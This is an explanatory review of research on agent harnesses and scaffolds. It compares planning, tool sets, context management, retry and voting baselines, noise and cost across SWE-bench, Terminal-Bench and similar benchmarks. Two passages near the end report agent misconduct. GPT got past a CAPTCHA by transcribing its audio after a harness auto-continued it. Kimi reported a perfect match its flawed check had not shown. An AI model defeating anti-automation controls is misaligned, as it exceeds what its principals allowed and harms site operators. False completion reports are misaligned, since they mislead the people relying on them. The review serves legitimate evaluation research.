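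Each model attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, once per setting. To find out why the scores changed, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each step in the agents' runs. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 94% of the time.

### A plan that stays in view

In the planning scaffold, the prompt instructs the model to begin any task of about three or more steps by breaking it into a to-do list. The model updates the list with a planning tool, marking one step as in progress and finished steps as completed. The software shows the model the current list before every turn as a reminder. Unlike the plan in Starace's planner-then-executor scaffold, this list can change as the agent learns more. To measure the scaffold's effect, Fan and colleagues removed the instructions, the reminders and the tool, though the model could still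 plan in its own reasoning.

The table gives success rates in percent and average costs per task, first without the plan and then with it.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cost | Terminal-Bench | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2 | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0 → 13.5 | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1 → 28.1 | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1 → 44.9 | $2.52 → $2.43 |
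| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0 → 68.6 | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3 → 37.1 | $3.71 → $2.22 |

The smallest model's gain on SWE-bench Verified, 0.76 in log-odds, is the only statistically significant change in success. The other three models' changes on that benchmark are all within about 0.1 of zero in log-odds, so the difference doesn't depend on the measurement scale. This is good evidence for the common view because the scaffold, tasks and model family are the same throughout. But the benefit is large at 30 billion parameters and gone at 120 billion, rather than declining steadily with size.

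The small model's main problem was stopping too early. Without the plan, its median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited any of the program's code. In most of those runs, it was still looking for the relevant code. With the plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 27.8% of runs ended without an edit. The model is presumably less likely to stop when it has a list of unfinished steps. Fan and colleagues tried only one form of planning, so a plain reminder to keep going might have worked as well.

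The two strongest models had the opposite problem. They nearly always made an edit, with or without the plan, but then kept checking it. The plan cut the 550-billion-parameter model's median run from 108 turns to 74 and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mostly by removing repeated checks. Costs on SWE-bench Verified fell by about 30% and 32%, respectively. The larger model solved ten fewer tasks out of 500, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. Measuring only success rate would therefore hide the plan's benefit to these models, which was lower cost.

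The 120-billion-parameter model fits neither pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the plan led it to make 43% more tool calls, but the share of runs without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. On Terminal-Bench, the plan shortened its longest runs and lowered the cost by about 26% without changing the success rate.

### Predefined tools or a bare shell

The full set of tools in this harness has three for reading and changing files, three for listing and searching them, one for fetching web pages, and a shell. In the comparison, Fan and colleagues removed every tool except the shell and kept the planning scaffold. Without the other tools, the software no longer refuses edits to unread files or automatically checks edited Python code for errors.

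The table shows success rates and costs with only the shell and then with the full set.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cost | Terminal-Bench | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 10.2 → 25.2 | $0.03 → $0.09 | 3.4 → 13.5 | $0.02 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 42.4 → 44.0 | $0.35 → $0.34 | 23.6 → 28.1 | $0.41 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 69.4 → 65.8 | $1.11 → $2.33 | 50.6 → 44.9 | $1.70 → $2.43 |
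| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 45.4 → 68.6 | $1.72 → $3.14 | 43.8 → 37.1 | $2.75 → $2.22 |

Within the Nemotron family, predefined tools help larger models less on both benchmarks, whether the benefit is measured in points or in log-odds, and they lower the largest model's scores. That drop is statistically significant on SWE-bench Verified but not on the much smaller Terminal-Bench.

The 30-billion-parameter model failed with the shell largely because it kept making tool calls it had learned in training, for tools that weren't available, instead of writing the equivalent commands. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Its score with the shell is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have done the programming. GPT-4o failed similarly in Bhambri and colleagues' ReAct test, because its commands were in a form the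 software didn't accept.

The 550-billion-parameter model used the shell to do several things at once. It made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench Verified than with the full set of tools, at less than half the cost. The biggest edit in a typical run grew from 18 lines to 54, and the model re-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. With separate tools, it had apparently split its work into many small steps.

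Mistral scored slightly higher than this model on SWE-bench Verified with the full set of tools, but its score fell 23 points with only a shell. Almost a third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% with the full set. It never found the right file in 41.4% of the tasks it failed with only a shell, up from 16.0% with the full set. Mistral seems to rely on dedicated tools to navigate a repository.

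On Terminal-Bench, Mistral solved six more tasks with only the shell than with all the tools available. Even with all the tools, it used the shell for 71.9% of its actions on the computer, compared with 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The six-task difference isn't statistically significant, but Mistral clearly didn't need the other tools for command-line work.

Parameter count and the score without the tools would not have predicted Mistral's result. Nemotron-3 120B is almost the same size and scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified with only the shell (42.4%, against Mistral's 45.4%), but the full set of tools added 1.6 points for Nemotron and 23.2 for Mistral. What a model has been trained to do can matter more than its general ability.

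### Managing the context

A long coding run can fill the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. In the simplest version of Fan and colleagues' harness, the run then fails. They compared this version with four ways of making room in the window.

1. When the history fills 60% of the usable window, the software replaces bulky older tool results with a short note. It saves the originals, and the model can ask for them back.
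2. If the history still exceeds 85% of the window, a separate call to the same model summarises the oldest part.
3. The instructions, the task and the most recent turns always stay in full.

The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified without any management and then with this method, for the smallest and largest windows tested.

| Model | 32,000-token window | 128,000-token window |
| --- | --- | --- |
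| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4 → 21.2 | 24.8 → 25.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4 → 42.2 | 40.2 → 44.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4 → 55.6 | 59.8 → 65.8 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6 → 63.8 | 67.4 → 68.6 |

With the small window, context management helped the stronger models far more than the weakest, on either scale, which is the reverse of the results for planning and predefined tools. Without it, about 79% of runs outgrew the window, and all four models scored about equally badly because few runs got as far as a repair. Freeing space in the window let the stronger models use their ability, but the weakest model then ran into its other problems, such as failing to find the right file.

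The 550-billion-parameter model also needed more context. With the large window and no context management, its median run lasted 70 turns, compared with 39 for the smallest model. Most models, though, had little need for the scaffold when they had the large window. The benefit of managing the context depends mainly on how long a run is relative to the window, and stronger models may well have longer runs.

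Letting models recover deleted results made little difference, with average success rates only 0.36 points apart between deletion with and without this option. The two strongest models hardly ever used it. Fan and colleagues conclude that it adds complexity without improving accuracy.

Planning and the choice of tools were tested only with the large context window and the most elaborate method of context management, so their effects could differ in other settings.

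### Freehand and the reversal with weaker models

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes much further than removing one part at a time. It applies to agent harnesses the "Bitter Lesson", the view that knowledge built into AI systems helps at first but general methods eventually outperform it. The paper argues that fixed workflows and tools help weaker models (a "crutch") but restrict the strongest ones (a "cage").

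Zeng and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, built a harness that leaves as much as possible to the model. They give the model a prompt of about 200 words with no workflow, and a shell as its only tool. The model sets the time limit for each command and edits its own conversation history, choosing what to keep. After every turn, a meter shows it how much context, money and time it has used.

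Faisal reports a comparison of Freehand with the vendors' own harnesses, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the five benchmarks included command-line, scientific and desktop tasks. Freehand scored higher in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark tested, by 5.1 points on average, at 49% lower cost. The widest margin was on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.1, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% with Freehand and 68.3% with Codex. Each of these tasks cost $3.96 with Freehand and $14.94 with Codex.

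With lower-tier models, the vendors' harnesses again performed better. The ranking of the harnesses therefore reversed between strong and weak models, with capacity measured by product tier.

The frontier results as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance. If the harnesses were equally good and the 11 comparisons independent, Freehand would win all of them about once in 2,000 attempts. The cause of the gain is much less clear, because Freehand differs from the other harnesses in its prompt, tools, time limits, memory and meter all at once. But it also beat a harness that had only a shell and kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, so having a single tool can't be the whole explanation.

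Zeng and colleagues also designed the winning harness themselves, and other teams have found smaller benefits. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran the same 80 coding tasks in vendors' harnesses and in a neutral one, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no clear average advantage for either kind. But the neutral harness wasn't built to be minimal, so the study doesn't test Freehand's design.

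Fan and colleagues' results partly support the argument. Their largest Nemotron model did better with only a shell, but the smallest did much worse. Not every fixed rule is a "cage", however. The plan made strong models cheaper to run with little or no loss of accuracy, and automatic context management helped them most when the context window was small. Freehand also depends on models managing their own history well. The strong models in the study seldom retrieved old results even when they could, though they may not have needed them.

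### Wider and smaller tests of the reversal

If strong models need less structure, they should lose less when they move from their vendor's harness to a generic one. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) checks this with results published by Ramp, a business-software company. Ramp ran models in their vendors' harnesses and in a generic harness with only a shell. For 13 of these models, the paper compares the change in success rate with the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses.

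| Model | Index score | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

More capable models tended to lose less, but the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the index accounts for only about 30% of the variation between models. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The top two models on the index are both from Anthropic, so the trend could partly reflect how one developer trains its models. Because this test measures capacity separately from the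 harness comparison, it avoids the problem of unlucky baseline runs.

The reversal didn't appear in a small informal test. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) built two harnesses and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in both, on eight tasks with two attempts each. One harness required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, and stopped every command after 20 seconds. The other had a single shell tool, let the model choose its time limits, and showed it a meter like Freehand's.

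With the prescribed workflow, Haiku, the weaker model, passed 14 of 16 attempts and Opus passed 15. Both passed all 16 with the minimal harness. All three failures came from one task, which Alfred and Bob had designed to show the effect of the time limit. The task required a 35-second build, but the limit was 20 seconds, and both models spent 8 to 10 turns trying to get around it. When the models could set the limit themselves, they chose a longer one and finished in three turns.

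Both models passed every other task in both harnesses, so the test could not show a prescribed workflow helping Haiku. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that the tasks were probably too easy for Haiku to need one. The build shows that a fixed rule can do harm regardless of capacity, since even a more capable model cannot make a 35-second command finish in 20 seconds.

Harder tasks can reveal differences between model tiers. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes an experiment in which Naresh Jain had agents build a web service that had to handle many kinds of failure. He ran each model ten times with a harness and ten times without, and checked the results with 178 tests the agents never saw. GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all 20 attempts, but used about 10.5 times as many tokens with the harness. A cheaper model succeeded in all ten attempts with the harness, but in only three of ten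 without it.

Jain's harness included detailed specifications with worked examples of the failure cases, as well as instructions for checking the work against them. Some of the cheaper model's gain may therefore have come from better information about what the service should do, as it does with demonstrations, rather than from the prescribed workflow. GPT-6 Sol had no room to improve on this task, so the harness only wasted money there. Its result doesn't show whether the same structure would help or hinder the stronger model on a service it sometimes got wrong.

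## Extra attempts, cost and chance as explanations of a gain

A scaffold can raise a model's success rate just by giving it more attempts. Self-Refine with three rounds of critique, for example, uses seven model calls, compared with one for a plain prompt. To show that the critique itself helps, a test has to compare it with another use of the same budget, such as retrying the task, sampling several answers and taking a vote, or using a larger model. A gain can also be due to chance, since an unchanged agent solves somewhat different tasks each time it runs.

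### Comparing scaffolds at equal budget

Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time, and a checker, such as a set of tests, detects any success. Two independent attempts both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so at least one succeeds 64% of the time. In a reflection loop, the model writes a lesson after a failed attempt and then tries again. With two attempts and the same checker, the loop must beat 64% to show that the lesson helps. If it scores 60%, it is 20 points better than a single attempt but 4 points worse than two independent attempts, so the lesson has lowered the success rate.

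With *n* attempts, the success rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the rate for one attempt. The benefit of a second attempt therefore depends on *p*.

| One attempt | Two attempts | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 9 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 64% | 24 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 84% | 24 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 2.40 |

A second attempt helps mid-range models most when the gain is measured in percentage points, but it helps the strongest model most when the gain is measured in log-odds. A study that compares a two-attempt scaffold with a single attempt could therefore find that the benefit depends on capacity even if the scaffold's instructions had no effect.

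The 64% figure is correct only if all tasks are equally hard. If the model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the others, a second attempt adds nothing. Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 17.9% of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt, 23.9% with two and 32.7% with six. The formula would give 32.7% after only two attempts and 69.5% after six. Because the formula overstates the gain from retries, researchers have to measure the retry baseline rather than calculate it.

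### Simple retries against Reflexion

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this case against Reflexion and two other coding agents. One was LDB, which checks a program's execution step by step to find errors, and the other was LATS, which explores a tree of alternative programs. They ran each agent five times on the 164 HumanEval problems and compared it with three simple strategies:

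- **Retry:** call the model again, up to five times in all, if its program fails the example tests supplied with the problem.
- **Warming:** do the same, but gradually raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.
- **Escalation:** start with a cheap model and move to more expensive ones if the tests fail.

The table gives average accuracy and the total cost of all 164 problems, at April 2024 prices.

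| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 with LDB | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 with Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| GPT-4 with LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retries | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4 with LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |

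Reflexion cost twice as much as a plain GPT-4 prompt and was no more accurate. Warming matched the best agent's accuracy at well under half the cost. Using a larger model was also more cost-effective than adding an elaborate scaffold to a smaller one, since plain GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 with LATS by 9 points at about a fifth of the cost.

LDB seems to help the weaker model more, adding 6.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.7 for GPT-4, although GPT-4 gains slightly more in log-odds. Retrying with the warming strategy gave GPT-4 almost the same gain as LDB, so extra attempts can explain that gain. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test retries with GPT-3.5 alone, so extra attempts could also explain its gain.

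The comparison with Reflexion is imperfect because Reflexion generated its own tests while the retries used the supplied ones, so some of the difference may come from the supplied tests being better. HumanEval is also easy for GPT-4, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection and debugging might help on harder programming tasks. In Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld test, Reflexion did beat plain retries with the same number of attempts.

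*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repairing a program with writing new ones at the same budget. Repair wasn't always better, especially at small budgets, and it worked best when the first programs were varied.

### Voting against self-review

When there are no tests to run, a developer can sample several answers and keep the most common one. Voting helps only if the model tends towards the right answer. With two possible answers and three votes, a model's accuracy on a question rises to 65% if it was 60% with a single answer, but falls to 35% if it was 40%. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't suit most agent tasks, such as program repair, where two correct answers are rarely identical.

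*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared voting with Reflexion and with debate, in which copies of a model discuss their answers. Each method could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting did better on four of five sets of reasoning questions and about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA. Reflexion was consistently the worst. The debating copies' answers became more alike with each round, which may have spread mistakes. Huang and colleagues also found that debate did worse than voting when both used the same number of responses.

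The Tree of Thoughts scaffold did beat voting at equal budget, but only with a strong model. It has the model propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best. Wang and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers to make 24. Tree of Thoughts did much worse than voting with GPT-3.5 but much better with GPT-4, because the other methods soon stopped improving with GPT-4. Extra computation can't explain that result, so the result is good evidence that some scaffolds need a capable model, though it comes from a single puzzle.

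Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran a more careful test with three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). The test used 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks and compared each method with voting given the same number of tokens as that method generated. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method reliably lost, and in all ten the model was reviewing its own output.

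Model size affected one kind of review, in which the model picked the best of its own eight answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, this scored 8.0 and 11.3 points below a simple vote over the same answers, but at 7 billion it scored only 2.0 and 1.3 points below. Rewriting answers stayed further behind voting. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting.

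With the smallest model, ordinary Reflexion never retried, because the model judged all its answers correct. Mirzaei gave Reflexion no outside feedback, so these results are better evidence about self-critique than about reflection on a failed test or a lost game. They provide no evidence about frontier models.

### Differences between identical runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies. The authors collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model's output should vary least.

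At that level of noise, two identical agents tested once each will often differ by a few points, and about one time in 20 by more than 4. Claims about capacity need even more data, because testing whether a scaffold helps one model more than another means comparing two gains, which takes four scores. If each score comes from a single run, the gains can differ by up to about 6 points by chance. In Fan and colleagues' planning result, the gains of the two smallest models differ by about 14 points, well above that range.

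*What Does a Harness Buy?*, by Liu and Han, compares the effect of switching harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same one. The first version, from October 2026, tested Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on five models, later extended to seven. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

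If a harness suited particular tasks, it should outperform other harnesses on them again in a second run. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness did better both times in five of these cases, and the better harness changed in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce.

A single run can also suggest an effect that isn't there. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 in the second. The second lead was statistically significant on its own, but the average lead over both runs was not. With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

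Some harness effects were too large to dismiss, and they differed in direction. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. In 34 of its runs on that set, the model's last response hit the length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue; 33 of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

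Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model on the hardest tasks, got its best scores on both those tasks and the larger set with mini-SWE-agent, the harness with the least structure. Although mini-SWE-agent's lead over Claude Code could be due to chance, the result doesn't support the view that weak models need an elaborate harness. Built-in reasoning may matter, because turning it off lowered this model's score on the hardest tasks by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but made no clear difference in the other two harnesses.

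As in Fan and colleagues' tests, context management made a much larger difference when the window was very small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a window of only 20,480 tokens. One version shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With that version, the agent solved 72 tasks instead of 43, a much larger difference than reruns usually produce.

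### What the extra structure costs

Harnesses differ more consistently in cost than in accuracy. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per task than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success.

The fixed instructions and tool descriptions explain part of this. They take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, and the harness resends them with every call. But shorter instructions don't always reduce total token use. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

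Vats and Golev (2026) report a much larger gap in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
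| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. With 50 tasks, even the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

The 40-fold figure probably overstates the difference in cost. Goose's total for Qwen averages only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. 750 seems too low for an agent that resends its instructions and history every turn, so Goose may not count the same tokens as OpenCode. Vats and Golev also list token accounting as a possible cause. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bills may differ by less than the token counts.

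Other comparisons show the same general pattern. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study that ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated each of 60 tasks three times. The choice of harness changed success rates by only a few points but multiplied costs. Arjmandi found that, with Claude Opus 4.8, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own. In that test, Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on repository tasks but 24 points better on contest problems, differences that the average success rates don't show.

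### When a costlier harness pays for itself

An expensive harness can save money if it makes a cheaper model reliable enough to use. *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) gives the costs of the web-service experiment in which GPT-6 Sol passed every test with or without a harness.

| Model and set-up | Successful runs | Average cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, no harness | 10 of 10 | $0.406 |
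| GPT-6 Sol, harness | 10 of 10 | $2.679 |
| GPT-6 Luna, harness | 10 of 10 | $0.273 |

The harness multiplied GPT-6 Sol's cost by almost seven and nearly tripled its running time, from about 7 minutes to 20. With the harness, GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model, was as reliable as Sol and cost 33% less than Sol on its own. Luna's rise from 3 successful runs to 10 is very unlikely to be luck. If the harness made no difference, the chance of such a rise would be about 1 in 300.

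Here too, the harness should be compared with retrying on the same budget. If Luna succeeds 30% of the time without the harness, a developer who runs the acceptance tests after each attempt and starts again on failure will need 3.3 attempts on average to succeed. Retrying would then be cheaper than the harness if each attempt cost less than about $0.08. Retrying also requires reliable acceptance tests, which Jain had for this service but many projects lack.

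## Differences between model families

Two models of similar ability can respond to the same harness in opposite ways. Some earlier results suggested this. On GAIA's harder questions, only the Claude models clearly benefited from separate roles, and Mistral-Medium-3.5's performance fell far more than that of a similarly sized Nemotron model when limited to a shell. Most tests of models from several developers change the whole harness rather than a single prompt or tool.

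### A lean harness that helps GPT and hurts Claude

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, paired five models with four harnesses and added two vendor pairings, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They ran each of the 22 pairings on three benchmarks, for 66 results in all:

- **TUA-Bench:** 120 tasks of general work in a terminal.
- **ALE-CLI:** 99 tasks from professional workflows.
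- **Terminal-Bench 4:** 63 hard command-line tasks.

Two of the harnesses show the contrast best. OpenHands has a terminal, a file editor, a task list and a "think" tool. PI has only a shell and tools to read, write and edit files. The table gives scores in percent, first in OpenHands and then in PI.

| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 → 58.2 | 53.1 → 50.2 | 57.1 → 30.2 |
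| GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 → 65.4 | 53.9 → 58.5 | 49.2 → 60.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 → 53.6 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 41.3 → 31.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 → 58.8 | 39.2 → 48.0 | 11.1 → 11.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 → 57.6 | 51.2 → 47.7 | 3.2 → 6.3 |

Switching from OpenHands to PI lowered Claude's score on all three benchmarks and raised GPT's on all three. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude led GPT by 8 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30 in PI, so the choice of harness would determine which model ranked higher on a leaderboard. Each score comes from one run per task, so GPT's gain of seven tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 could be due to chance, but Claude's loss of 17 tasks is too large to be explained that way.

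Whether PI helped or hurt a model did not follow its capacity. GPT, one of the two strongest models on Terminal-Bench 4, did better with PI, and so did the much weaker Kimi on the other two benchmarks. Claude and GLM did worse with it on all three.

### How the harness returns errors

To find out why, Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task in different harnesses. In ten pairs of OpenHands and PI runs, they found 192 signs of failure, such as error messages. The model itself started the response to 180 of them. The harness rarely repaired a failure, but it determined whether the model received a usable report of it.

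Kimi often issued malformed tool calls. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action, and it ended 55 runs this way. In 48 of them, Kimi was repeating an edit command without the required content. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one task, Kimi had finished designing its solution, but OpenHands stopped the run after four malformed edits, before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and in openJiuwen, a framework with separate tools for writing and editing files.

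PI has a different weakness in setting no default time limit on commands. In 34 runs on two of the benchmarks, the last command never finished, so the agent received nothing more before the deadline. GPT set its own time limit on 56–67% of its commands in PI, which may be why it did well with so little support.

One of Kimi's tasks was to move a text box in an image using the editor GIMP. In both PI and openJiuwen, Kimi's command left GIMP waiting for input. PI waited until the 40-minute deadline, and Kimi failed. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found that its script never closed GIMP and that GIMP had already saved the image, and it checked the result. The openJiuwen run took 11 minutes.

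openJiuwen also asks the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, whereas PI ends the run. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over its next-best harness. Some of that lead has other causes, though. Connection errors at the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and these counted as failures. Li and colleagues also assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves and gave it reminders of the remaining time on two benchmarks. Their analysis explains Kimi's and GPT's results better than Claude's large loss in PI.

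openJiuwen prompts the model to check its work before finishing, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs that Li and colleagues read. In one task, Kimi had to build a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. When asked to check, it repeated a flawed comparison for seven more turns and again reported a perfect match, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

A higher score can also come from behaviour that a developer doesn't want. When GPT reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, it stopped and asked the user for help in all three harnesses examined. The openJiuwen harness automatically sent a message to continue, and GPT then transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, got past it and earned full marks.

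### Mixed effects and uniform gains

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for such interactions in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' accuracy and cost. Their data covers 18 models from four developers on eight benchmarks. On most benchmarks, they compared a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that benchmark.

On GAIA, switching to a specialised research scaffold made some models more accurate and others less. Any two models kept the same accuracy order after the switch only about 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold in which the model debugs its own program consistently raised accuracy and lowered cost. Across the leaderboard, mixed effects were about as common as uniform ones, so a result from one model may not carry over to others.

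These results depend heavily on a single baseline, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model writes Python code for every action, including a web search. A model that handles this format badly would appear to benefit from almost any alternative. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that another baseline would give different results, and that the specialised scaffolds may be too closely tailored to their own benchmarks to work well elsewhere.

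*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast on 39 tasks that require an agent to reproduce published research from its code. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Vendor's harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

The two models scored about the same in OpenCode and in their vendors' harnesses. In CORE-Agent, Claude solved every task and GPT solved only 20. GPT's reasoning setting was the same in CORE-Agent and Codex, so it can't explain the 17-task difference between GPT's scores in those two harnesses.

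How GPT obtained its answers may explain part of the difference. In CORE-Agent, GPT read a value off an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the models tested, this method worked 93% of the time when the original code had run properly, but about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

### Are weaker models more sensitive?

In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), ten models attempted 274 general work tasks once in each of seven harnesses, with partial credit for incomplete work. The researchers measured each model's sensitivity to the harness as the standard deviation of its average scores across the seven harnesses. Models with higher overall scores tended to be less sensitive, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without the most sensitive model, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows five of the ten models.

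| Model | Average | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) |
| Kimi K3 | 66.0 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.2 | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) |

Part of this correlation is automatic, because a very bad result in one harness both lowers a model's average and raises its sensitivity. Ranking the models by median score, which a single bad result affects less, weakens the correlation to −0.60. With only ten models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

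Parameter count doesn't explain the pattern either. Gemma and Qwen are about the same size, but Gemma's scores span 7 points and Qwen's span 39. In a sample of 261 runs in Goose, Qwen called tools that didn't exist 69 times, and all but one of these calls were attempts to read a file. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so other models used its shell instead. OpenCode has one, and Qwen made no such errors there. Correcting a call didn't always lead to a successful run. In one task, Qwen eventually found the information it needed but left six of the required files missing.

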